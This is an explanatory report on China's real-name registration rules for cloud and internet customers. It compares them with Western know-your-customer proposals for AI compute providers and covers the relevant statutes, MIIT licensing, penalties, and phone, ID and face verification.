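# China's Real-Name Registration Rules for Cloud and Internet Service Customers

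## Real-name registration and the customer checks proposed for AI computing

China's real-name registration rules require people and organisations to give their true identity before they receive a telecom or internet service, including phone numbers, social media accounts, domain names and rented servers. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 24 until 1 January 2026) sets the general rule for network operators, and Article 21 of the 2022 Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law explicitly covers cloud services. A provider that complies therefore has a name on file for everyone who rents a server from it in mainland China, from a student with a small website to a company training an AI model.

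Since about 2023, researchers and officials, most of them in the United States, have argued that companies renting out large amounts of computing power for AI should know their customers too. On paper, China's rule came first and goes further, since it covers customers of every size. Whether it already meets the requirements in the Western proposals depends on what one wants to know about a customer. A provider can have a customer's real name without knowing who owns the company behind it or what the company is doing with the machines.

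### Renting computers

Cloud computing means using someone else's computers over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition, written for the US standards agency NIST, describes a service in which customers obtain server time automatically, without dealing with any employee of the provider, and the provider meters what each customer uses. The provider therefore knows fairly exactly how much a customer has used, even though it may never meet that customer.

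The kind of cloud computing that matters most here is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider rents out processing, storage and networks, and the customer installs any software it chooses, including the operating system. Unlike a web-based email provider, which runs the application itself, an IaaS provider does not know what its customers use the service for. The same rented machines could host an online shop or a fraudulent copy of a bank's website, or train a language model.

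AI developers are heavy users of such services. The most advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, say developers often rent because of the upfront cost of building these. Some of the largest AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. A rule about customers would not cover these companies unless it also applied to a company's use of its own machines, which Heim and colleagues think it should.

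### Why governments want to know who rents compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes the case for identifying the people who rent compute, meaning computing capacity, chiefly the chips that train and run AI models. Its starting point was a gap in US export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because a provider can cut off rented access at any time, whereas a chip cannot be recalled once sold. They also expected a ban to push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers.

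Egan and Heim's other argument is about safety. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and they feared that future ones might help amateurs design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If a government knew who was buying the most compute, it would know which developers to talk to. They therefore proposed checks only above a threshold, at first roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In 2023 that would have covered a handful of models. The compute proposals would have providers learn a great deal about very few customers, whereas Chinese registration has no threshold and collects a little information about everyone.

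US policy has since moved unevenly in this direction. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify their foreign customers. In November 2026, its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed place.

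US export rules can also require providers inside China to check their customers. BIS now reviews exports of certain chips to China case by case instead of refusing them. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, reports in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that, as a condition, the final recipients must screen their own customers so that no unauthorised party can use the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that received chips on those terms would have to run an American-style check on customers it had already registered under Chinese law. If the Chinese registration were equivalent, the extra screening would add little.

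There are good reasons to doubt that customer checks are enough. A customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among several, in different countries if need be. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the check at any single provider technically simple and coordination between providers the hard part. *Beyond Training* (2026) raises a newer difficulty. Training a large model is a long job for an identifiable client, but running a finished model (inference) involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software, and monitoring those intrudes much more on users' privacy. The same paper reports the objection that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made the cloud less of a bottleneck. Knowing the customer's identity is still useful, because even an investigation after the fact has to start with a name.

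### Four questions about a customer

"Know your customer" (KYC) checks come from banking. Besides identifying customers, US banks must by law assess the risk each one poses, check the risky ones more closely, find out who owns the companies they serve, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Banks were slow to comply. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers also split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same with compute.

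Their list of possible requirements for compute providers, which they adapted from the banking rules, contains four different things that a customer check can establish:

1. Who holds the account?
2. Is that identity true?
3. Who owns or controls the holder?
4. What is the service for?

Suppose a trading company rents a thousand AI chips. To learn who holds the account, the provider asks for the company's name, registered address and directors' names. The company fills in these details itself, so they may be false. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of the information that cloud companies routinely collect, such as names, billing addresses and the network addresses they connect from.

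Verifying a customer's identity means comparing what the customer says with an independent record, such as a state register of companies or of ID cards. Egan and Heim consider this feasible because companies already give the same documents to their banks.

A customer's registration details can all be accurate without showing who controls it. The company may exist and its director may be a real person who agreed to the rental, while someone else provides the money and gives the orders. That person is the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The US Treasury's definition, which Egan and Heim adopt, covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. The "ultimate parent" in the November 2026 rule is a related but narrower idea, since a parent is itself a company and may have owners of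 its own. Where a well-resourced customer is hiding its identity, Heim and colleagues think providers may need what banks call enhanced due diligence, which can go as far as commissioning intelligence reports on the owners.

Intended use, or what the customer plans to do with the service, is the most awkward of the four. Egan and Heim would ask for a general statement of purpose and then watch for a mismatch, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model but whose pattern of use looks like training. They concede that such statements are difficult to verify. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data. The provider can still see how many chips a job uses, how they are arranged, and how many hours they run.

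Western proposals generally cover the customer's identity, beneficial ownership, key personnel and stated purpose, the four elements Ansari includes in know-your-customer (KYC) checks for compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes recording the customer's intended AI projects and refusing large-scale compute to anyone unverified. Real-name registration, as the term suggests, concerns the customer's name and whether it is genuine. Whether Chinese providers also learn about owners and purposes depends on other rules and on their own practice.

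### Who supervises in China

Three national bodies divide the work. Article 8 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, sets out their roles in general terms. The cybersecurity and informatisation authorities handle overall planning and coordination. At national level, this means the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The telecom and police authorities supervise within their own fields.

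The telecom authority, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), licenses telecom and cloud businesses, so a cloud company must deal with it to operate. Websites hosted on the mainland must also register with MIIT. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and wants to find whoever used an account or server to commit an offence. Article 28 of the same law requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security investigations. In January 2026, the Ministry of Public Security also published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law for comment. The two ministries may therefore need the same customer record for different purposes.

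### How registration became law

*Real-Name Registration Rules and the Fading Digital Anonymity in China* (Lee and Liu, 2016), published in a US law review, traces the policy to 2003, when the government ordered internet cafés to collect customers' identification. The stated aims were to fight crime and protect minors. Extending registration to people who wrote online was harder. Beijing failed to impose it on bloggers in 2006 after users, news media and technology companies protested, and Hangzhou passed a regulation in 2009 but chose not to enforce it.

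National law followed on 28 December 2012, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted a Decision on Strengthening Online Information Protection. Its preamble lists its aims as information security, the lawful rights of citizens and organisations, national security and the public interest. Officials defended registration as a remedy for libel, fraud, pornography and rumours. In July 2015 the legislature published a draft Cybersecurity Law, which Lee and Liu expected to pass nearly unchanged. That September, after several years of deliberation, MIIT began to enforce registration for mobile phone users. The Cybersecurity Law passed in November 2016 and took effect on 1 June 2017. Its first article adds "cyberspace sovereignty" to the earlier aims of security and public interest.

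None of these aims concerns compute. The officials who explained the policy wanted to be able to find the person who had posted or done something, and a name and an ID number help greatly with that. The compute proposals are motivated by concern about what a customer might build, which a name alone does little to reveal. This difference in purpose probably explains much of the difference in what the two systems collect.

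### The end of anonymity, and how far it went

Critics saw another motive, arguing that registration would frighten people out of criticising officials or exposing corruption. The chair of the Internet Society of China had described the government's goal as a state of "no anonymity" online. Lee and Liu share much of the critics' concern but describe the mechanism more precisely than that phrase does. Microblog users could keep a nickname on their public pages, but they could no longer hide their identity from the company or the state.

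The evidence for a chilling effect was mixed when Lee and Liu wrote. One preliminary study found markedly fewer politically sensitive microblog posts after registration began, while other observers saw no great decline in online activism. Lee and Liu rely more on evidence from South Korea, which introduced compulsory registration in 2007. Hackers there stole the identification numbers of 35 million internet users, studies found online defamation as common under the rules as without them, and the Constitutional Court struck the system down. The theft is relevant to any scheme that requires companies to store identity documents, including those now under discussion for AI computing.

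Lee and Liu call the Chinese approach a "Network Authoritarian Model", in which the state uses private companies' resources for political surveillance. Heim and colleagues also want private companies to act as intermediaries for the state, much as airlines check passengers and banks check clients. The two arrangements have very different purposes, but both fail when the company has little reason to cooperate. Verification cost money and drove users away from Sina, which ran one of China's largest microblogs. Sina told investors in 2012 that it had not fully implemented registration, and it continued to let unverified users post.

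That finding may not fully apply to cloud services. Lee and Liu relied largely on press reports and company filings about social media, where accounts were free and the biggest platforms claimed more than 300 million users each. Cloud companies bill their customers, so they start with payment details that microblogs never had. Lee and Liu's account also stops in 2015, when, as they describe it, China had no reliable technology for verifying identities online and no settled plan for doing so. Underground dealers sold fake verification details to microbloggers, and some users ran "ID Card Generator" software to invent identity numbers, which work only where nobody checks them against state records.

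## What Chinese law and MIIT rules require of cloud providers

A cloud company in mainland China has registration duties under several texts. The Cybersecurity Law contains the general real-name rule. The National People's Congress's *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) (the "Fraud Law") repeats that rule for a longer list of services. MIIT's licensing rules rank below the two statutes. Together, these texts clearly require a provider to ask for a customer's real name, but they are much vaguer about how the provider should verify it.

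### The rule in the Cybersecurity Law

The real-name rule takes up one paragraph of Article 26. It binds "network operators" and, in the 2026 translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers these services:

- network access and domain name registration;
- the connection of landline and mobile phones;
- services "such as information publication or instant messaging".

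The words "such as" leave the last group open-ended.

The operator must require true identity information when it signs an agreement with the user or confirms that it will provide the service. The article does not require the operator to ask again later, so a record that was accurate at signing can go out of date, for instance when a company changes its directors or an employee passes the login to somebody else.

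If the user does not give true information, the operator must not provide the service. Article 26 makes no exception for free trials or short rentals. Its other paragraph commits the state to a "trusted online identity strategy" and to supporting electronic identity checks, but places no duty on providers.

The law applies to networks within mainland China, which excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, as CSET's translators explain. On its face, the rule therefore does not cover servers that a Chinese cloud company runs in Hong Kong or Singapore, even when it rents them to a customer it has already registered on the mainland.

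Most writing about the real-name registration rule still calls it Article 24, its old number. *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (Library of Congress, 2026) explains that amendments in force since 1 January 2026 inserted new provisions and raised the numbers of many existing articles by two. Article 24 now concerns product security, so a contract or compliance manual that still cites it for customer registration cites the wrong duty. The article forbids suppliers to install malicious programs and requires them to repair security flaws and continue maintenance for the agreed period.

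Article 20, one of the insertions, promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power, along with stronger risk monitoring and security supervision. It adds no check on the people who rent computing power.

### Is renting compute "network access"?

Article 26 does not mention clouds or computing, so it covers a company that rents out servers only if the company arranges "network access" for the customer or offers another of the listed services. The article is easy to apply when the customer has a website, because the provider connects the site to the internet. It is harder to apply when the customer rents chips to train a model. That customer already has an internet connection, which it uses to send in data and collect the finished model, so in ordinary language it is paying for computation rather than network access.

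MIIT has used the term more broadly. In a bulletin on telecom services, the ministry (工业和信息化部, 2018) described a campaign to clean up the "internet network access service market", which required companies without a licence for cloud or content-delivery services to stop offering them from 1 January 2018. MIIT evidently regarded cloud companies as part of the access market.

However, the ministry's licensing categories give some support to the narrower reading. *云服务行业信用管理蓝皮书* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018), a "blue book" on trustworthiness in the cloud industry, counts licences for "internet access services" separately from licences for data centres, and cloud belongs with the data centres. The name of a clean-up campaign is also weak evidence of what the legislature meant by a phrase in a statute.

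A cloud company would still have been unwise to rely on the narrow reading, because the ministry that licensed it held the broad one. But until the end of 2022, the wording was unclear about customers who used the cloud only for computing.

### The Fraud Law names cloud services

The Fraud Law, in force since 1 December 2022, removed that doubt by naming cloud services explicitly. Article 21 applies to telecom businesses and internet service providers, and item 3 of its list covers domain name registration and "server hosting, space rental, cloud services, or content distribution services". A company that rents out AI chips over the internet provides a cloud service, whatever "network access" means. If it rents out whole machines, it may also be hosting servers.

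The Fraud Law does not define cloud services or distinguish between kinds of them, and it sets no minimum size. The timing and the ban are the same as in the Cybersecurity Law. Although the law is about fraud, and Article 6 puts the police in charge of fighting it, every cloud customer must register, including those not suspected of any link to fraud.

Article 3 covers foreign organisations only if they defraud people in mainland China or provide services that help others to do so. A foreign data centre with an honest customer does neither, so the article does not extend real-name registration to cloud computing in other countries.

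### Asking for a true name and checking it

Under both statutes, providers must *require* true identity information from customers. Neither Article 26 nor Article 21 mentions an ID database, a company register or any other record to check customers' answers against. Read literally, they would allow a provider to use a form with mandatory fields and turn away anyone who left them blank.

There is a fair argument that the legislature deliberately chose not to require cloud companies to verify their customers, because the text of the Fraud Law explicitly imposes similar duties on other businesses. In the same chapter, companies that package or distribute mobile apps must register and verify the identity of the developer and operator, and verify the app's functions and purposes (Article 23). Companies that direct web addresses to servers must verify that domain registrations are authentic (Article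 24). Banks must identify beneficial owners (Article 15).

The opposing argument relies on the word "true" in Article 64 of the Cybersecurity Law, which penalises operators that fail to ask for identity information and also those that serve users who have not given true information. A provider that accepts an invented name has served such a user, even if it asked for a real one. It cannot know whether it is breaking the law unless it checks. The possibility of a fine therefore gives it a reason to verify identities, but the strength of that reason depends on whether regulators actually punish providers that customers have deceived.

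Other rules expressly require identity checks. The broadest is Article 21 of the Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since 2016. It requires telecom, internet, financial and certain other businesses to check their customers' identity, and forbids them to serve anyone whose identity is unclear or who refuses the check. It does not name cloud services, but a cloud company with a telecom licence fits the description.

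MIIT's own version of the rule is in Article 24 of its 2017 measures on telecom business permits (*电信业务经营许可管理办法*). The article makes companies that provide "access services" require true identity information from users "and check it" (并予以查验). The scope of "access services" is again unclear. Other items in the article bar these companies from connecting websites that lack the required registration and make them monitor the sites they connect for illegal content, so a very narrow reading could limit the identity check to website hosting. MIIT's broad use of "access" in its 2018 bulletin suggests that the ministry would disagree.

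The statute that plainly covers cloud services does not require providers to verify their customers' identities. That requirement comes from rules that do not mention the cloud by name. Read together, the statute and the rules probably oblige a cloud company to check its customers, but they leave the method open. The Chinese verb in the permit measures, *chayan*, means to inspect or check. A clerk who looks at a photograph of an ID card has arguably done that, and so has a company that queries the police database, which is a far stronger test.

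The Fraud Law also requires checks after a customer has opened an account. Under Article 22, internet service providers must re-verify accounts that look abnormal and that they suspect are involved in fraud, and must restrict or suspend service where the rules require it. The police and telecom authorities can also make a provider verify every internet account registered with a phone card linked to fraud. Depending on the risk, the provider may then have to limit or close those accounts or bar the holder from registering again.

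The Fraud Law gives customers some protection against mistaken restrictions. A provider that restricts a customer must tell them why, what documents to submit and how to appeal, and must lift the restriction immediately if the appeal succeeds (Article 32).

The word "re-verify" seems to imply that the account had already been verified, which slightly supports the broader reading of Article 21. Article 22 is a limited safeguard for compute, though, because suspicion of fraud triggers it. A customer that pays on time and spends three months training a model gives the provider no reason under this article to check it again, no matter who is behind it or what the model is for.

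### The licence behind the cloud business

The State Council's *Telecommunications Regulations* (国务院, *中华人民共和国电信条例*, 2000) require a licence to run a telecom business, and a catalogue lists the businesses covered. Companies operating in more than one province apply to MIIT, and those operating in only one apply to its local counterpart.

The catalogue attached to the regulations includes email, voicemail and internet access, but not data centres or cloud computing. The State Council lets MIIT adjust the list. In its 2015 edition, in force since 1 March 2016, MIIT put cloud computing under the existing heading of internet data centres and called it "internet resource collaboration services". The definition covers storage, development tools and the running of applications on data-centre equipment that customers share and can scale up or down.

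Lawyers and officials have read this definition in nearly opposite ways. Morrison Foerster argued in a note republished on Mondaq that it covered ready-made software and development platforms but perhaps not pure infrastructure as a service. Li and colleagues write that it mainly means infrastructure and platforms, while ready-made software belongs in whichever category suits its function. They worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, including in its centre for handling telecom business applications, so their reading is probably closer to how officials apply the catalogue. The difference matters less than it might because Morrison Foerster thought a pure infrastructure provider would still need a data-centre licence, though perhaps without the special entry for cloud.

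A cloud company needs registered capital of at least RMB 10 million to get a licence covering several provinces, or RMB 1 million for a single province. The licence lasts five years. The permit measures also require applicants to give MIIT their articles of association, ownership structure, shareholder information, and network and information security plans. Article 24 of the measures does not require cloud companies to collect ownership information from their own customers.

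In mid-2018, Li and colleagues counted 301 companies with a licence for cloud services. MIIT had licensed 219 of them, and provincial authorities had licensed the rest. They were a small fraction of the 54,257 companies with some kind of value-added telecom licence. Foreign-owned firms were largely absent at the time. In a note on rules from 2016, Morrison Foerster said it knew of no data-centre licence for any company with foreign investment, and described foreign cloud brands working through Chinese partners that held the licence.

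According to China Daily's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026), MIIT has approved 166 foreign-funded firms in pilot zones since February 2025, for services that include data centres and internet access. These firms must follow Chinese laws and regulations, so a foreign-owned data centre in a pilot zone has the same registration duties as its Chinese competitors.

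### A draft for the cloud and a clean-up of the market

On 24 November 2016, MIIT published a draft notice on regulating the cloud service market and invited comments. According to the Morrison Foerster note, the draft would have required providers to register customers under their real names, supervise how customers used the platform, report unlawful use to MIIT, and remove and record illegal content. Platforms serving domestic users would have had to be in mainland China. The draft would also have barred foreign companies from signing contracts directly with users or selling a service under their own brand alone.

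The lawyers expected few changes before the final version and advised companies to start preparing. In August 2018, 21 months later, Li and colleagues still referred to the notice as a draft for comment, and MIIT appears never to have adopted it. A voluntary industry code, which 55 companies had signed by then, used the draft's clauses on technical partnerships to separate acceptable cooperation from the lending of licences. The draft is evidence of what MIIT wanted in 2016, but no provider has to obey it. The Cybersecurity Law, and later the Fraud Law, made its registration clause largely redundant.

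The ministry adopted a broader measure two months after the draft. China Justice Observer lists the *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market* (2017) as valid and issued on 17 January 2017. According to CBL Translations' *Improving and Regulating the Internet Services Market* (2017), the notice targeted unlawful business practices among data centres, internet service providers and content-delivery networks. Much of the foreign coverage focused on virtual private networks, which many people in China used to get around censorship.

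A less noticed passage matters more for cloud computing. It requires the basic telecom carriers, which own the lines, to strictly examine both the qualifications and the purposes of whoever leases them. It also bars the carriers from supplying infrastructure, network addresses or bandwidth to anyone who would use them to run a data centre or similar business without a licence. Global Voices quotes the passage in Chinese but translates it loosely, as an order to all internet service providers to review and censor their clients' use of servers.

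Unlike Article 26, this customer check includes a question about use. However, it applies one level higher up, where the carrier checks the cloud company, mainly to see whether it has a licence. Nothing in the passage requires the cloud company to check what the people who rent its servers use them for.

### Model training as data-centre business

The ministry has since dealt with AI computing more directly, in guidance on how data centres should protect customer data. The text, *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引*, is an annex with no issuer or date on its first page. China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025) attributes it to MIIT's General Office and dates it 13 January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted measures to strengthen customer data* (2025) gives the same ministry and date, while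 Global Times's *China to strengthen internet data center security, ensuring economic and national stability* (2025) reports the release on the 14th.

The guidance starts from the telecom catalogue and divides data-centre business into hosting servers, storing data and computing with data. Computing includes model training and compute scheduling (allocating jobs to available machines). MIIT therefore regards renting out capacity to train an AI model as data-centre business, which requires a licence. A company that sells only AI compute also has a weaker argument that its business is too new to fall under the existing telecom rules.

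The guidance calls for a "customer management mechanism" to protect customers. Under this mechanism, the data centre sorts customers by type and by how much protection their data needs, offers them suitable security, and pays special attention to Party and government bodies. In a summary, the phrase could easily be mistaken for a know-your-customer rule, but the guidance contains no identity check.

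The guidance's provisions on compute are closer to Western proposals. Under them, compute providers should be able to monitor use in real time, detect and warn of abnormal use, and respond by changing the allocation or cutting off resources. The guidance does not define "abnormal", but in context it seems to mean use that threatens the system's security or fair allocation, such as a hijacked account that suddenly occupies hundreds of chips. A large training run that a customer had ordered and paid for would presumably look normal.

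Under the same guidance, data centres are not to collect, store or use customer data in any form without the customer's authorisation, unless another law provides otherwise. A provider may monitor how much computing a customer does but generally must not inspect the content. Egan and Heim's proposal makes much the same distinction. MIIT has asked for the monitoring equipment that such a scheme would need, but for data security. The guidance sets no penalties of its own.

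### Logs and help for the police

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to monitor and record the state of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This requirement matters almost as much as the registration rule, because a customer's name is of limited use to an investigator who cannot connect it with an event. The logs can help show which account was connected to a machine at a given time, but not necessarily what the machine was computing.

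Six months is also a short time for some purposes. The logs should still exist if the police learn of a scam website within weeks. A dangerous model, however, might appear a year after someone trained it on rented chips. By then, the provider may still have the customer's name, but under this article it could lawfully have deleted the records linking the customer to the training run.

Article 30, formerly Article 28, requires providers to support police and state security investigations. It sets no threshold of seriousness and does not list what an agency may ask for. Article 26 of the Fraud Law repeats this duty for fraud cases. The Fraud Law also requires a provider that finds signs of fraud while monitoring to report them to the police or another competent authority without being asked.

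The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep user information secret, forbids them to collect personal information unrelated to the service, and generally forbids them to share personal information without consent (Articles 42 to 44). Article 65 of the Telecommunications Regulations allows only the police, state security agencies and prosecutors to inspect the content of communications, for national security or criminal investigations and under legal procedures. These provisions restrain companies and private parties much more than they restrain the state. They might make a cautious provider reluctant to ask for more than the registration rules require, such as personal details of a corporate customer's shareholders.

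### What a provider risks

Penalties for neglecting real-name registration are stricter under the Fraud Law than under the Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 64 of the Cybersecurity Law, the authorities first order the operator to correct the failure, and fine it only if it refuses or the case is serious. Under the Fraud Law, even a minor breach brings a warning, public criticism or a fine as well as the order to correct, and the maximum fine is ten times as high.

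| Provision | Failure | Consequences for the company | Fines for responsible staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 64 | Not requiring true identity, or serving users who have not given it | Order to correct; RMB 50,000–500,000 if it refuses or the case is serious; possible suspension or loss of licence | RMB 10,000–100,000 on refusal or in serious cases |
| Fraud Law, Article 41 | Not carrying out real-name registration, not verifying accounts tied to fraud-linked phone cards, or refusing to assist an investigation | Order to correct, with a warning, public criticism or RMB 50,000–500,000; if serious, RMB 500,000–5 million and possible suspension or loss of licence | RMB 10,000–200,000 in serious cases |
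| Fraud Law, Article 43 | Not taking reasonable care to detect services that support fraud | Same fines as Article 41; possible suspension, but no loss of licence | RMB 10,000–200,000 in serious cases |
| MIIT permit measures, Article 48 | Not checking identity when providing access services | Order to correct and a warning; possible fine of RMB 5,000–30,000 | None |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | Breach of security duties, including the six-month log rule | Order to correct and a warning, with a possible fine of RMB 10,000–50,000; more for refusal or harm, up to RMB 10 million in the gravest cases | Up to RMB 1 million in the gravest cases |
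| Telecommunications Regulations, Article 69 | Running a telecom business without a licence | Confiscation of illegal gains and a fine of three to five times their amount; RMB 100,000–1 million if gains are below RMB 50,000 or absent; possible suspension | None |

At the exchange rate CSET's translators give for April 2026, RMB 500,000 is about $74,000 and RMB 5 million about $735,000. A large cloud company could pay either without much trouble. The only MIIT provision here that explicitly requires access providers to check a user's identity carries the smallest fine in the table, although the permit measures defer to the Cybersecurity Law where that law sets its own penalty.

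A company that loses its licence can no longer operate lawfully. Under the permit measures, even a modest penalty from telecom authorities puts a company on a public list of poor performers, normally for a year. Another penalty within three years, if serious enough, moves the company and its senior managers to a list of "dishonest" operators. Telecom carriers must consider both lists when deciding whom to supply. According to Li and colleagues, the authorities may refuse new licences and renewals to companies on the dishonest list.

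Victims and prosecutors can also bring claims against providers. Article 46 of the Fraud Law makes providers liable for damage that their own violations cause, and Article 47 lets prosecutors sue in the public interest. A victim would presumably have to show that the missing identity check caused the loss, which is harder than showing that the provider skipped the check.

### From the duty to the practice

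These texts set out what providers must do and what inspectors may punish, but they do not show how many providers comply. For example, Sina was letting unverified microblog users post, which no one could have learned from the rules alone.

MIIT checks compliance in several ways. The permit measures require every licensed company to report each year on its business, its security arrangements and how it follows the telecom rules. Officials also inspect companies at random by reviewing documents, visiting sites or monitoring the network, and may hire outside firms to help. Companies that provide access must connect their management systems to the regulator's and submit data regularly. However, companies write their own annual reports, and inspectors can examine only a sample of customer records.

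In June 2018 MIIT put 523 companies on its first list of poor performers because they had failed to file their annual reports. None of the 219 cloud companies licensed by the ministry was on the list. This showed that they had filed their reports, though Li and colleagues took it as a sign of good self-discipline. The same blue book gave its top rating, AAA, to eleven cloud companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei. Companies earned points for a clean regulatory record, following the industry code and having reliable servers, but the scoring had no separate item for checking customers' identities.

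## How a customer's identity is checked: national ID, phone number and business licence

A cloud provider in China usually relies on identity checks that others have already made: the police when they issued an ID card, a phone company when it sold a SIM card, a bank when it opened an account, or the company registry when it granted a business licence. The provider compares what the customer enters with one or more of these records, usually by computer. Most of the records are based on the same ID card, so a customer who passes several checks may not have given independent proofs of identity.

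### The phone number

Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud ask for a mainland Chinese mobile number when somebody opens an account on their Chinese sites. The number is evidence of the customer's identity because phone companies must register their subscribers.

The basic rules are in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* (2013). Anyone who opens a phone line must show a valid document, such as an ID card, a household register, a military ID, a travel permit for residents of Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan, or a foreign passport. An organisation must show its business licence or a similar certificate, and the employee acting for it must also show personal ID and a letter of authorisation. The phone company checks the documents and records the name, number and address on them. It must refuse anyone who uses a forged document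 or somebody else's, and must keep the records for two years after the service ends, compared with a minimum of six months for network logs.

The verb for "inspect" is again *chayan*, which leaves the method open. MIIT was more specific in its 2016 opinions on phone fraud, *关于进一步防范和打击通讯信息诈骗工作的实施意见*. It told phone companies to verify new customers with ID-card readers and "networked verification" (a comparison with a central record), and to photograph them in the shop. Customers who signed up online had to go through a live video check. The companies had to register every existing user by the end of 2016 and cut off those who missed the deadline. MIIT also limited each person to five SIM cards per phone company, so someone could hold more by using several companies.

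A face check followed on 1 December 2019. Caixin Global's *China Begins Facial-Recognition ID Checks for SIM Card Buyers* (2019) reports that phone companies had to use artificial intelligence or other means to confirm that buyers matched the ID they presented. Customers had to record themselves turning their heads and blinking, according to a China Unicom source cited in DW's *China launches face scans for new phones* (2019). These movements make it harder to pass the check with someone else's photograph.

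TechNode (2019) reported that one of MIIT's aims was to stop people reselling SIM cards. The face check makes it harder to buy cards with other people's IDs. It does much less to stop someone from buying a card with their own ID and then giving it to someone else, because it checks only the buyer. Numbers opened before December 2019 may also have passed only the older, weaker checks.

The National People's Congress added further controls in Articles 9 to 12 of the Fraud Law:

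- Phone companies are responsible for registration by their agents, such as the small shops that sell SIM cards for them (Article 9).
- Nobody may apply for more cards than state rules allow, and phone companies may refuse suspicious applications. MIIT must arrange a system for checking how many cards each person holds, and people must be able to look up the cards registered in their own name (Article 10).
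- Phone companies must re-verify the holders of abnormal cards that they suspect are involved in fraud, and may restrict or suspend a card if the holder fails (Article 11).
- Special rules apply to Internet of Things cards, the SIM cards that connect machines such as electricity meters (Article 12).

The lookup service lets people find out whether somebody has used their ID, but only if they think to check, and it covers phone cards rather than cloud accounts. The Fraud Law also increased the fines for phone companies. The 2013 regulations set a maximum fine of RMB 30,000 for registration failures, while a serious failure can now bring a fine of RMB 5 million.

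The rules on Internet of Things cards are the most demanding of the four. Before selling one, a phone company must assess the buyer's risk and refuse any buyer who fails. It must then use technical measures to restrict the card to particular functions, situations and equipment. A manufacturer that sells devices with these cards inside must verify and register its customers and send their identities to the phone company. If a card is used abnormally, the phone company may suspend it or recheck who is using it and for what purpose.

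The Fraud Law requires a risk assessment of a customer who buys a SIM card for a vending machine, but not of one who rents a thousand AI chips. This assessment is much closer to a Western know-your-customer rule than anything the law requires of cloud providers. As with mobile apps, legislators required companies to ask about use where they saw a risk of fraud.

### What a cloud account inherits from a phone number

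When a customer enters a code sent by text message, the cloud provider learns that the customer could read messages to that number at that moment, but not the subscriber's name, which the phone company holds.

The police can use the number to connect the two sets of records. They can ask the phone company who subscribes to the number on a cloud account, or use their Article 22 powers to find the accounts registered with a suspect SIM card. This works best if the subscriber and the user are the same person. If the card is registered to a relative, an employer or somebody who sold it, the police have a lead but not the user's name.

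A customer can also use one phone number for several accounts, up to three on Huawei Cloud and six on Alibaba Cloud. This helps customers who want to keep projects separate, and the provider can still see that the accounts share a number.

### Matching a person with the national ID

Mainland citizens have an 18-character ID number. The first six digits are a code for a place, the next eight give the date of birth, the next three distinguish people with the same place and date, and the last is a check character calculated from the other 17. Multiplying the first 17 digits by the weights 7, 9, 10, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1, 6, 3, 7, 9, 10, 5, 8, 4 and 2, and adding the products, gives a sum S. The check character is (12 − S) mod 11, with X standing for 10.

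This catches typing errors, but anyone can do the calculation, so a program like the "ID Card Generator" that some microblog users ran can produce numbers that look valid. A website that tests only the format will accept them.

Checking the name and number against the police's population records is a far better test, since an invented number will normally fail. A match shows that a person with that name and number exists, but not that this person is the applicant. Anyone who has copied the details from a photo of an ID card, or found them in leaked data, can enter them correctly.

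A face check deals with that weakness. Huawei Cloud's account guide, *账号中心 用户指南* (2025), describes a check that uses a video of about three seconds. Software asks for a nod or a blink to test whether a live person is in front of the camera, then tests whether the face belongs to the person named on the ID. Huawei warns customers not to use recorded footage and says it logs such attempts and freezes the account.

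Huawei does not name the database used for the face check, and in 2016 MIIT did not name the one used for "networked verification". But the police issue ID cards and hold the photographs, so these comparisons ultimately depend on police data. The cloud company does not need access to the police files, only to be told whether the details match.

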